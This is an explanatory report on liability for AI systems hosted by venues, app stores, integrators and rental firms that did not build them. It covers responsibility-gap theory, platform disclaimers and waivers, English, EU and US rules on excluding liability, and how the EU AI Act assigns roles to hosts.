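# Who answers for an AI system hosted by a venue or platform that did not build it

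## The parties to a hosted AI system and what a responsibility gap is

A hosted AI system is one that a business or institution presents, lists or runs but that another company, the developer, built. Hosts include a shopping centre with a hired robot, an app store that offers a chatbot, a museum with a talking guide, and a retailer whose customer service runs on another company's language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text). Someone hurt by such a system usually deals with the host first, and the host's terms usually state that the developer is solely responsible. The developer may be on another continent and never have heard of the place where the accident happened.

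Philosophers and lawyers worry that arrangements like this will leave a responsibility gap, where several parties contribute to a harm but none can properly be blamed or held liable for it. Real gaps may be less common than the term suggests. Often somebody is liable but is hard to find or to get money from.

### Four kinds of host

Venues and event organisers control the physical setting. They decide where a machine stands, how close visitors may come, how many staff watch it and when it is switched off. They know their visitors better than anyone else, but they know little about the machine beyond what the supplier tells them. Their income comes from rent, tickets and stand fees, so they value a robot roughly by how many extra visitors it brings in. Maps of the AI supply chain, the network of firms that together produce and run AI systems, do not always have a category for them. *Recourse,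 Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the participants into infrastructure providers, data providers, model providers, intermediaries, user-facing firms and users, and a landlord who rents out a hall fits none of these well.

Online stores and model libraries (collections of trained models for download) can refuse an item, rank it, label it or take it down. They know what the developer wrote about it, how many people downloaded it and who complained, but they seldom know what a customer builds with it. They earn commissions, subscriptions or hosting fees. Some also compete with the developers whose work they sell. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, offer other developers' models alongside their own (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023, *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*). Stores also carry agent skills, which are downloadable packages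 of instructions, sometimes with program code, that give an AI agent a new ability. An agent here is an AI system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions.

An integrator builds another company's AI into its own product or service. Cobbe and colleagues mention exam-monitoring software for universities that repackages Amazon's facial recognition. The integrator chooses the purpose, writes the instructions, decides what else the model can access, and earns the revenue from the finished product. It knows its customers but knows little about how the developer trained the model. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that integrators are often smaller and less technically able than the developer. Yet integrators adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs.

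Rental and cloud suppliers sell use instead of ownership. A robot rental firm charges by the day or the event. It controls maintenance and settings, chooses its customers, and knows the machine's history, but it loses much of its hands-on control after delivery unless it sends an operator. A cloud supplier keeps the model on its own computers and charges for each request. According to Cobbe and colleagues, such suppliers make few checks, if any, on who their customers are or what they intend. They offer smaller customers a standard contract, reserve the right to change or withdraw the service, and disclaim responsibility for what happens through its use. A cloud supplier therefore keeps control after the sale, and an overnight update to its model may change how the integrator's product behaves.

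### A robot in a shopping centre

The following case is invented. A shopping centre in an EU country lets its hall to an event organiser. The organiser hires a humanoid robot from a rental firm. The robot's manufacturer is outside the EU. The rental firm has added an agent skill from an online store and a voice assistant that it built on a rented model. The robot strikes a child, and the damages come to €400,000.

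All four kinds of host are present, and the rental firm is two of them because it rents out the robot and built the voice assistant into it. Including the manufacturer, the model supplier and the skill's author, at least seven parties had some part in putting this machine in front of this child. The EU's AI Act uses its own labels for them, which do not match these everyday ones exactly.

### Negligence, strict liability and joint liability

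Being liable means having a legal obligation, which after an injury is usually to pay compensation. Hopkins and colleagues call this response reparation, and distinguish it from stopping a harm, correcting it and preventing the next one. Most accident law concerns compensation, and three basic ideas govern who owes it.

Negligence is liability for taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken. The injured person normally has to show that the other party owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it, and caused a foreseeable kind of injury as a result. *Computers, Information Technology, the Internet, Ethics, Society and Human Values*, a teaching page from Queensborough Community College, ties the standard of care to a person's profession or position, so a court would expect a robot rental firm to know more about motors and sensors than the landlord of a hall. If every firm in the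 running case took sensible precautions and the robot still hit the child, a negligence claim fails.

Strict liability applies even when nobody was careless. In the standard example, a producer owes compensation if the injured person proves that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. That can still be hard to prove, because somebody has to find out what the machine did and why. The Queensborough page also describes a mixed situation, in which a firm modifies a software product for a client and a failure involves both strict liability for the program and negligence in the modification. The rental firm did something similar when it added a voice assistant to a robot that another company had made, although actual product law on modifications is less clear-cut than this teaching example.

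Joint liability, which lawyers often call "joint and several", arises when more than one party is liable for the same injury. The injured person may claim the whole sum from any one of them, and whoever pays can then recover the others' shares from them. Suppose, for illustration, that a court put the manufacturer's share of the €400,000 at 50 per cent, the rental firm's at 30 and the organiser's at 20. The family could collect all €400,000 from the organiser, which would then have to seek €200,000 from the manufacturer and €120,000 from the rental firm. Under the alternative, proportionate liability, each party owes only its own share. If the manufacturer could not be made to pay, the family would get only €200,000. The choice of rule therefore determines whether the other defendants or the child bears the risk that one defendant cannot be made to pay.

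### Many hands

All three ideas have to apply to somebody, and it is hard to say whom when many people contributed. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about the modern state, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. The usual responses were to blame the person in charge or to blame everyone collectively. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility, and argued for judging each person by what they caused and what they chose.

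In a 1996 essay, Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, examines how that essay applies to machine learning. The essay describes four barriers to accountability, one of which is many hands. The others are that software makers dismiss errors as unavoidable "bugs", that people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and that the software industry insists on owning its products while its licence terms deny liability for what they do. Nissenbaum called this last barrier ownership without liability, and it is familiar from the terms of app stores and rented models.

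People can still be responsible for an outcome when many others contributed to it. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, starts from the standard view that people are responsible for an outcome if their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He then argues against excuses, including that somebody else would have done it anyway. The organiser, for example, might say that if it had not put a robot on show, the next tenant of the hall would have. But if this excuse works for one party, it works for each of the others, and no one is responsible for something that several people plainly did. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient act.

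Ignorance is the other common excuse. Thompson rejects it if the ignorance was deliberate or negligent. Executives need not have foreseen the exact mistake, on this view, if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. This matters for robots because an organiser can foresee that a moving machine in a crowd may hit somebody, even without being able to predict a particular swing of its arm.

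Thompson concedes that in an oil spill or a financial crisis, the damage can exceed what the separate faults of individuals add up to. His remedy is to appoint overseers in advance to watch how an organisation works and get its defects fixed, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail. Somebody inside a single organisation has the authority to appoint them, but in a string of separate companies nobody does unless a contract or a law grants it.

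### Matthias and the learning machine

The problem of many hands would also arise with a badly built grandstand. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that machines that learn create a further problem, even when only one or two parties are involved.

The argument starts from the premise that it is just to hold people responsible only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, from which the operator can learn what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the results as long as the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. For example, someone who burns the house down with a candle is at fault, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes.

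A machine that keeps learning in use upsets this division because its behaviour comes to depend on what it has encountered since it left the factory. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which nobody can read as a set of rules. A machine that learns by trial and error will also make some errors by design. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict what the machine will do in a given situation, so neither has enough control to be fairly held responsible. Matthias thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines, which leaves a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

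One of Matthias's examples closely resembles the running case. An advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot pet, learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops around an apartment and injures a small child. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer is responsible, or the parents who switched it on, or possibly nobody.

Matthias's argument has weak points, and some are visible in his own footnotes. In one, he says he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together, which makes it easy to overlook that the law can require payment without blaming anyone. In another, he discusses a lift that learns traffic patterns and strands an executive on the 34th floor, and he accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of the dangers. This is a large concession because it shifts attention from what the machine did at a given moment to the decision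 to put it among people, which somebody did control.

The technology has also moved on, and many models now learn nothing while in use and change only when the supplier updates them. They can still surprise their users. Reed and colleagues argue that AI agents are unpredictable because a person sets the goal and the system picks the means. They also cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who proposes that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable. Negligence claims would often fail if courts took that view, but many would survive if courts instead asked Thompson's question, whether a mishap of this general kind was likely.

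### Are the gaps rare, or harmless?

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman divides the philosophers who have addressed the question into those who doubt that such gaps exist, those who accept them but see little cause for concern, and those who accept them and are concerned. Daniel Tigard is in the first group. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he rejects the assumption that AI systems create a gap, which is shared by people who want a moratorium on these systems and people who hope to bridge the gap.

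Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, leaves some room for gaps. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. The engineer is to blame for not trying, even though he could not have predicted exactly what the vehicle would do. A gap can therefore arise only where the harm is not due to carelessness or malice, and Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to identify such situations. He also denies that gaps would encourage bad behaviour, because careless firms can still be blamed, sued for damages and punished, and so have the same reasons to be careful as before. He adds that making somebody pay need not be unjust even where nobody is to blame.

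This is convincing for the lone engineer. But to exclude the problem of many hands, Königs stipulates that the engineer designed, built, programmed and operated the vehicle alone, though he expects some of his findings to apply to that problem too. A hosted system raises the problem he set aside. It is quite possible that each of the seven parties took reasonable care over its own part and that none of them had the job of checking how the parts worked together. In that case, there may be no careless party. Such a gap does harm even if it leaves incentives intact, because the child's family is still €400,000 short.

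### The accountability horizon

Taking care requires information, and firms in a supply chain have little of it about one another. A firm generally knows the parties it deals with directly and may know whom those parties deal with in turn, but it may know nothing about anyone further removed. Cobbe and colleagues call the point beyond which an actor cannot see the accountability horizon.

In the running case, the shopping centre knows the organiser and perhaps the rental firm. It probably doesn't know that the robot's voice runs on a rented model, or who wrote the skill. The skill's author deals with an online store and may know nothing about the customers except how many downloads there have been. Only the rental firm deals with both sides, and it may know very little about how the model works.

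As a result, ordinary risk assessment starts to fail. A proper assessment needs to cover both how the system was made and where it will be used, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases no single actor knows enough about both. Reed and colleagues give several reasons why a risk may stay hidden from the business that finally uses the system. A supplier may withhold what it knows, most likely for commercial reasons, or may be unaware of the risk. The risk may also come from the way the components interact, and appear only once they run together. This last possibility is a particular problem for a robot with an added voice and an added skill, because each supplier can truthfully report that its own part passed its tests. The horizon also affects evidence, because a firm that does not know to whom it may have to explain itself does not know which records to keep.

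Outsiders also have a limited view of AI supply chains. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted relationships between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, and they warn that responsibility becomes fragmented when many organisations jointly produce a system. Their data do not include private deals. The search started from 36 large model developers, and coverage is densest around such companies, so it is likely to be least complete for small firms that hire out robots or rooms.

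The horizon can be pushed back, however. Cobbe and colleagues suggest several ways to do this, including "know your customer" checks like those banks make, though they admit that some would reveal only another step or two of the supply chain. A host can also ask its supplier what the system contains. If it never asked, Thompson's point about negligent ignorance applies, and not having known is a poor defence.

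### Blame, liability and payment

After an accident, people tend to confuse three complaints: that nobody is to blame, that nobody is liable, and that somebody is liable but nobody can make them pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that writers often conflate responsibility with liability. Even specialists disagree about what a responsibility gap is. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes splitting it into two narrower ones.

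Blame is a moral matter. If everyone in the running case was careful, perhaps no one deserves blame, but the family may still have a good claim, because strict liability for a defective product does not require fault. A firm can also behave carelessly and owe nothing, because a legal rule shields it or because the family cannot prove that its carelessness caused the injury. Cooper and colleagues point out that societies sometimes make a party answerable for reasons other than direct responsibility for the harm, such as its ability to pay or to explain what happened.

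Nobody is legally liable if the family can prove neither negligence nor a defect and no other rule applies. If nobody deserves blame either, this is a responsibility gap in the full sense.

The remaining complaint describes a recovery gap, in which someone is legally liable but the injured person cannot identify them, reach them or make them pay. In the running case, this could arise because the manufacturer has no assets in the EU, the skill's author is known only by a username, or the rental firm is a small company with one expensive robot and no suitable insurance. A stricter liability rule would not help a family that already has a sound claim against a manufacturer it cannot reach, but having an insured defendant in its own country would help.

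## What hosts' disclaimers say and whom they bind

A disclaimer is a statement meant to avoid or reduce a business's legal responsibility. Hosts put disclaimers in terms of use, exhibitor rules and signs at the door, and will probably cite them soon after someone complains about an accident. Many have less legal force than they appear to, either because the injured person never agreed to them or because the law does not let a business disclaim that kind of liability.

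Disclaimers also differ in purpose. A host may deny that it plays any real part, refuse to promise that the system works, limit what it will pay, leave the checking to the user, or ask people to give up their right to sue. Most hosts combine several of these clauses.

### Denying a role

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs an online marketplace for other companies' software and tells customers that it is not a party to the agreements between buyers and sellers. In a blog post for public-sector buyers, AWS compares the marketplace to a farmers' market and denies being a reseller, pointing out that the invoice names the actual seller. The marketplace also lists AI agents. According to AWS's *AI agent products*, some agents run on the vendor's computers, while others run in the customer's own AWS environment. The farmers' market comparison fits the second group less well, because AWS supplies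 the computing as well as the marketplace.

In its App Store terms for British customers, last updated in September 2025, Apple calls itself the developers' agent and makes each developer solely responsible for claims about its app, subject to local law. But under the same terms, an Irish Apple company is the "merchant of record" for customers in Britain and the EU and supplies their licence, so they could reasonably reply that Apple sold them the app. Apple's *Instructions for Minimum Terms of Developer's End-User License Agreement* requires Mac App Store developers to repeat this disclaimer in their own licences. The customer must acknowledge that the developer, not Apple, handles product liability claims, including those of third parties. The developer must also give a name, address and telephone number, which would help anyone trying to find it after an accident.

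In its *U.S. Terms of Use*, Uber treats driverless cars as the service of independent "Third-Party Providers" and denies that it controls, manages or directs them. It adds that nothing it does for safety makes a provider its agent or employee. But Uber first issued safety guidance to its partners in 2022, and its updated *2025 Safety Guidelines for Autonomous Mobility and Delivery Providers* has an appendix on testing cars before they run without a driver. Uber also collects the fare and reserves the right to set it. These activities don't prove that Uber has legal control over how a car drives, but they go beyond introducing riders to providers.

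Uber also declares that it is not a common carrier, the legal term for a business that transports members of the public for payment. In *Railroad Company v. Lockwood* (1873), the US Supreme Court held that a common carrier could not contract out of liability for its own negligence, so a company that might be classed as one has a practical reason to call itself a marketplace instead.

Courts usually judge a host by what it did rather than by how its disclaimer describes its role. Air Canada, for example, tried and failed to avoid responsibility for what a chatbot on its website had told a customer.

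### Warranties, caps and the duty to check

Model libraries and skill directories generally refuse to give a warranty, which is a promise about quality. Hugging Face, which runs a large model library, offers everything "as is" in its *Terms of Service* (2022), with no promise that a model is accurate, secure or free of errors. It wrote these terms two months before ChatGPT appeared, and ConductAtlas' monitoring page, *Hugging Face Terms of Service*, showed no change to them as of October 2026.

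According to its *Terms of use*, the skill directory skills.sh runs automated security scans but does not guarantee that any skill is safe. It tells users to read a skill's instruction file and source code before installing it on a system that matters. Partner companies also audit the skills, and skills.sh excludes any skill that fails every audit. A skill that passes only one audit can therefore stay in the directory, although users can see the results on its page.

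Other hosts divide up the checking in similar ways. OpenClaw's *Security* page invites reports of faults in ClawHub, a registry of skills and plugins, but directs reports about a skill's own code to the skill's publisher. The chipmaker NVIDIA told people that by installing the AI agent demonstration it had prepared for its GTC conference, they took responsibility for all third-party components, including reviewing their security. The AI developer Anthropic, which runs a directory of software that works with its models, reserves the right to test submissions but accepts no duty to monitor them. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) state that people use third-party services and integrations at their own risk.

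Some hosts also cap what they will pay. Hugging Face sets the limit at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, or $50 for a free service, with exceptions for fraud, gross negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. Anthropic's limit is the greater of six months' fees and $100. The law firm Freeths reports in *"One more thing…" and 76,000 Words* that Apple caps its liability to app developers at $50.

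Uber excludes damages for personal injury and death altogether instead of capping them, even where its own negligence contributed. It lists them among indirect losses such as lost profits and lost data, although a broken leg is a direct result of a car crash. In the same section, Uber says it does not intend to remove consumer rights that the law protects, so a passenger cannot tell from the clause alone how much of it is valid. Apple tells British customers that nothing in its terms limits its liability for death or personal injury.

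In their 2026 exhibitor guide, the organisers of CES, a technology trade fair in Las Vegas, deny responsibility for injuries to exhibitors and their employees and agents, but the clause does not mention visitors. For claims by other people, the organisers rely on an indemnity from the exhibitor. This determines who ultimately pays but does not reduce the injured person's rights.

### Waivers

A waiver is an agreement to give up a claim, here before anything has gone wrong. The fullest example comes from Motional, which operates driverless cars, and not from Uber, the platform that dispatches them. Motional's *Liability Waiver for Rides* covers trips booked through Uber and treats riding in the car as agreement. Riders accept the risk of serious injury and death, and Motional limits its total liability to the fare.

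The exceptions matter more than the cap. Motional accepts full liability for gross negligence, reckless or intentional misconduct, and injuries caused by a design defect in the vehicle. Because software drives the car, a passenger could argue that a bad decision at a junction was a design defect. If a court agreed, the waiver would mostly protect Motional against claims of ordinary carelessness in running the cars, such as a missed brake inspection.

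The table gives a short example of each type of clause. Hosts often spread their terms over several documents, so a host may have a clause even where the table shows a dash.

| Company | Denies a role | Refuses a warranty | Caps or excludes damages | Leaves checking or risk to the user | Waiver or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple (app store, UK) | "acts as an agent for App Providers" | no "other promises or warranties" | Excludes lost profits; keeps liability for "death or personal injury" | – | – |
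| Hugging Face (model library) | Uploaders "solely responsible" for what they post | "as is" | 12 months' fees, or $50 if free | "at your own risk" | – |
| skills.sh (skill directory) | "We do not own, host, or relicense skill content" | "without warranty of any kind" | – | "Always review a skill's SKILL.md" | – |
| Anthropic (software directory and user terms) | "not obligated to monitor" | "no representations or warranties" | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | "at your own risk" | – |
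| AWS (cloud marketplace) | "not a party to these agreements" | – | – | Customer answers for "all activities that occur under your account" | – |
| CES (trade fair) | – | – | "will not be responsible for injury" to exhibitors and their staff | – | – |
| Uber (ride-hailing) | "does not control, manage or direct" providers | "does not guarantee" their safety | Excludes "personal injury or death" | "entire risk" stays with the user | Release from losses in disputes with third parties |
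| Motional (driverless cars) | – | – | The fare | – | "Riding in the autonomous vehicle constitutes your agreement" |

### Whom a clause binds

A contract binds the people who agreed to it. A developer agrees to Anthropic's directory terms by submitting software, an exhibitor agrees to the fair's rules by signing for a stand, and a customer agrees to an app store's terms by opening an account. The host can hold each of them to those terms, within the law's limits.

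A passenger who clicks "I accept" on Motional's waiver has plainly agreed to something, but agreement is less certain if they only get into the car, because they may never have seen the page. American courts generally ask whether the terms were visible enough for a reasonable person to notice, and whether that person would have understood that going ahead meant accepting them.

It is even harder to say whether terms bind a customer's guests. Uber requires most disputes to go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the claim instead of a judge and jury. It extends this requirement to the customer's guests, spouse and heirs, and makes the customer responsible for showing guests the terms. People normally cannot sign away the rights of others without their authority, but American courts make exceptions, for example when a guest asked the customer to book for them or bases a claim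 on the contract they want to avoid. Courts can also hold customers to terms that they say someone else accepted. In *McGinty v. Uber* (2024), a New Jersey appeals court sent a couple's injury claim to arbitration even though the couple said their young daughter had accepted the terms while ordering food.

Disclaimers don't bind bystanders, who never agreed to them. If a driverless car hits a pedestrian, neither Uber's terms nor Motional's waiver affects the pedestrian's claim. Hugging Face's cap on its liability to "any third party" doesn't bind a stranger either. Nor does the acknowledgement that Apple has developers put into their licences, because the customer who makes it cannot agree on a third party's behalf.

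A contract can more easily benefit outsiders than bind them. Apple requires app developers to name it in their user agreements as a third-party beneficiary, meaning someone outside a contract who may enforce it. Anthropic's disclaimers also protect its suppliers. A user may therefore face a disclaimer that protects a company with which they have no contract.

A sign at the entrance usually creates no contract either, though it may have some effect as a warning. "Keep two metres from the robot" gives visitors a chance to protect themselves, unlike "The management accepts no responsibility".

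### Limits in England and the European Union

In England, a business cannot exclude or restrict its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 applies this rule to dealings between traders and consumers, and the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 applies it to other cases, including contracts between businesses. Both Acts cover notices as well as contract terms. A visitor does not accept a risk merely by knowing about such a notice or agreeing to it. If the CES organisers held their fair in London, their clause on injuries to exhibitors' staff would not protect them against a claim that their negligence caused the injury.

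English law is more flexible about other kinds of loss, such as a corrupted database. A disclaimer must be fair if it applies to a consumer, and reasonable if it applies between businesses. A $50 cap on liability in a free directory's terms might well be reasonable between two companies.

English courts have also dealt with businesses that deny having any duty. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor valued a house for a mortgage lender and disclaimed responsibility to the buyer, who relied on the valuation. The House of Lords treated the disclaimer as an attempt to exclude liability and held that it failed the 1977 Act's reasonableness test. A host that writes "we only provide the space" therefore cannot count on that wording to avoid the Act.

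For defective products, Article 15 of the EU's new Product Liability Directive bars a company from using a contract to limit or exclude its liability to an injured person under the directive. The directive covers software and applies to products first supplied or put into service in the EU after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which has a similar ban. The ban helps only against companies that the directive makes liable, and these often don't include the host.

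Negligence claims in the EU depend mostly on national law. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, unfair terms do not bind consumers. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that exclude or limit a business's liability for a consumer's death or injury. Germany's Civil Code is stricter and bans standard terms that exclude liability for negligent injury.

In the running case, the child and the parents have not agreed to any terms set by the manufacturer, the rental firm or the skill store, and a sign in the hall would be very unlikely to defeat their claim. The rental firm, however, accepted the store's terms when it downloaded the skill. If it paid the €400,000 and sought a contribution from the store, a valid $50 cap would limit its recovery to $50.

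### Waivers in American courts

There is no single American rule on waivers of negligence claims, because each state makes its own. The most influential decision is *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963). Hugh Tunkl had to sign a release to enter a university hospital, and later sued over negligent treatment. California's Supreme Court refused to enforce the release because it affected the public interest. It listed six signs of such a case:

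- the business is of a kind suitable for public regulation
- it offers a service of great importance to the public, often a necessity
- it offers the service to anyone who qualifies
- it has much greater bargaining power than the customer
- it uses a standard contract and does not let customers pay more to keep their rights
- the customer is under its control and exposed to its carelessness

A release can be invalid even if the transaction lacks some of the six *Tunkl* factors. A driverless taxi service has most of them, since states regulate transport, the terms are standard and the passenger cannot take the wheel. The factor it fits least well is necessity, at least where passengers can easily call a car with a human driver. A robot that dances at a trade fair looks more like recreation, and courts that follow *Tunkl* have often enforced waivers for recreation.

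In *Copeland v. HealthSouth* (2018), Tennessee replaced the *Tunkl* factors with a broader test that considers bargaining power, clear wording and public policy. A hospital patient had signed a release before a transport company took him to a medical appointment, and he fell while getting into the company's van afterward. The court refused to enforce the release.

Virginia's Supreme Court went further in *Hiett v. Lake Barcroft Community Association* (1992), a case about a swimmer injured in a triathlon. It held that advance releases from liability for negligent injury are void. Colorado enforces many clear and fairly made waivers, and a state law lets parents waive a child's negligence claims in advance. New Jersey does not let parents waive such claims against a commercial business. In *Hojnowski v. Vans Skate Park* (2006), its Supreme Court refused to enforce a mother's waiver of her son's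 claim but upheld her agreement to take the claim to arbitration instead of court.

Even states that enforce waivers usually limit them. California generally does not enforce a release from liability for gross negligence, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care, as its Supreme Court confirmed in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007). Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, a summary that courts often follow, waivers do not bar injury claims over defects in new products. Motional's exceptions for gross negligence and design defects follow these limits fairly closely.

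### When a disclaimer is reasonable

Hosts have a serious argument for disclaiming responsibility. A company that cannot inspect or alter a system can do little to make it safer, and it may be unfair to hold the company to a promise it cannot keep. A model library that had to guarantee every upload, whatever customers built with it, would probably turn away small developers or charge far more.

This argument supports letting a host describe its role accurately and refuse to guarantee other people's work. It also supports a cap on commercial losses, which vary enormously between customers and which a business customer can insure against. And it supports asking a software company to read a skill's code before installing it, because the company has people who can.

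It gives much less support for leaving the checking to someone who knows even less than the host. A taxi passenger cannot test a car's software, and many people who install an agent skill cannot read code. For them, an instruction to check first mainly lets the host say afterwards that it told them to.

Nor does it support excluding liability for the host's own negligence, as Uber's terms do. A host that cannot see inside a system still decides whether to list it, where to put it and how to handle complaints. The CES organisers, for instance, can tell that a robot stands too close to an aisle without understanding its neural network. They approve stand designs in advance and may remove an exhibit that breaks their rules.

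skills.sh, Anthropic and Uber all do some checking or reserve the right to, so none can claim to be wholly unable to inspect. But if every check made a host liable for whatever it missed, hosts would have a reason to check less. That makes Uber's statement that its safety work does not turn its partners into its agents defensible. The statement would not excuse Uber if it learned that a partner's cars were failing to brake and kept sending them to passengers.

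## Finding the host's role under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, sets rules for AI systems across the European Union. A company's duties depend on what it does with a system, so a host that calls itself a venue or marketplace may still have some. The roles most relevant to hosts are provider (the Act's word for the developer), importer, distributor and deployer, and one company can hold several of them for the same system. Regulators enforce the duties with fines, which for most breaches can be up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Injured people have to seek compensation under other laws.

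The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules on high-risk systems and took some robots almost entirely out of the Act. Guides written before then are often wrong on both points.

A host can find its position by working through these questions in order:

1. Is it an AI system, and does anyone supply or use it in the EU? If not, the Act does not apply.
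2. Is it high-risk, and by which route? The answer determines most of the duties and their starting dates.
3. Has the host put its own name on the system, substantially modified it or changed its purpose? If so, the host may have become the provider.
4. Does the host supply the system to others? It may then be a distributor or importer.
5. Does the host use the system under its own authority? It is then a deployer.
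6. Does the system converse with people, generate content, or read emotions or other traits from faces and voices? Article 50 may then require a notice or label, even if the system is not high-risk.

A host should go through the whole list even after a "yes", because of the overlap between roles.

### Is it an AI system supplied or used in the EU?

Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A robot that uses a camera to steer around shoppers almost certainly meets this definition, but one that only plays back a recorded dance may not.

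According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. The Act defines a distributor as someone who makes an AI *system* available, so a library that only offers model files for download does not fit the definition. An agent skill made up of written instructions also looks more like a component than a system.

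The Act covers deployers based in the EU and providers anywhere that supply systems in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. For online sales, Austria's communications regulator, RTR, explains in *Actors* that the offer must target EU customers, not just be accessible to them. Relevant signs include the delivery area, languages and means of payment.

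The Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, banned or covered by Article 50, so a museum cannot assume that a free chatbot is exempt.

### Is it high-risk, and by which route?

Most AI systems are not high-risk. While preparing its original proposal, the Commission estimated that 85 per cent would face no requirements.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes to high-risk status. One covers systems intended for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which fall into eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The rules for these systems apply from December 2, 2027. A talking museum guide or a dancing robot would not normally be on the list, but a robot that reads shoppers' moods from their faces would be.

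The other way a system can be high-risk is under the product safety laws in Annex I. It must be a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the law must require an outside body to assess the product. These rules apply from August 2, 2028. The July amendments narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A feature that only helps users or adds convenience, such as software that makes a robot tell jokes, no longer counts unless its failure would endanger somebody. Software that stops the robot from walking into people does count. The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* notes that, under the Commission's draft, only the Act's own definition determines what is a safety component. A robot does not become high-risk because its radio needs an outside assessment only for interference.

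The amending law moved the EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers most robots, from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. If an AI system is high-risk only because of a Section B law, very little of the AI Act applies to it beyond the classification rule. Articles 25, 26 and 50, which contain most of the provisions a host would look for, do not apply.

The Commission must instead add AI requirements to machinery law, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. They must reflect the Act's design requirements and some of the provider's duties, including those on quality management and incident reports. Article 26, which covers deployers, is not among the provisions they must reflect. A manufacturer will therefore have to build a robot that records logs and can be overseen by a person, but the amendment does not require the Commission to make the firm that hires the robot keep those logs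 or oversee it. This is probably the most important change of 2026 for a host.

The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment where a machine relies on certain kinds of machine learning for a safety function. Oddly, a robot that uses such a system to avoid people can therefore be high-risk and fall outside Article 50, while a robot with a conventional sensor that cuts the power is still covered. The classification rule does not apply to Annex I products until August 2028. Until then, a cautious host would assume that Article 50 covers every robot that converses, because a lawyer could argue that no robot is yet high-risk by this route.

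A provider that lawfully supplied one unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date can keep supplying units of the same design without meeting the new requirements. A business could therefore buy a new machine in 2029 and have no Article 26 duties because the model dates from 2027. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

### Has the host become the provider?

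Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties in three situations:

- it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- it substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk
- it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

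These duties are heavy and include risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, which is the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements.

The rule on names applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the duties differently. RTR paraphrases this as "irrespective of contractual agreements", which would make the host the provider whatever its contract said. The Act's wording could also mean that the host and the original provider may agree on who carries out the duties. A host would be taking a risk if it sold a high-risk system under its own brand and relied on the contract to protect it from regulators.

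All three situations involve a high-risk system, so Article 25 does not cover a museum that puts its logo on an ordinary chatbot. The museum could still be a provider under the general definition, which includes anyone who has a system developed and puts it into service under their own name. A museum that commissions a guide called "Ask the Museum" fits this definition well. One that only adds its logo to a finished product is harder to classify, because it did not have the product developed.

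A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose. The idea comes from ordinary product law. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) takes a rule of thumb from the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. Under that rule, a change is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and requires new protective measures. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

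In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department starts using it to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Together these changes would probably be substantial. The answer is less clear if the retailer only extends the system to all its vacancies, or adjusts the scoring through a menu the supplier provides. It depends largely on how broadly the supplier drew up the original assessment, so a host should ask to see which changes the assessment covers.

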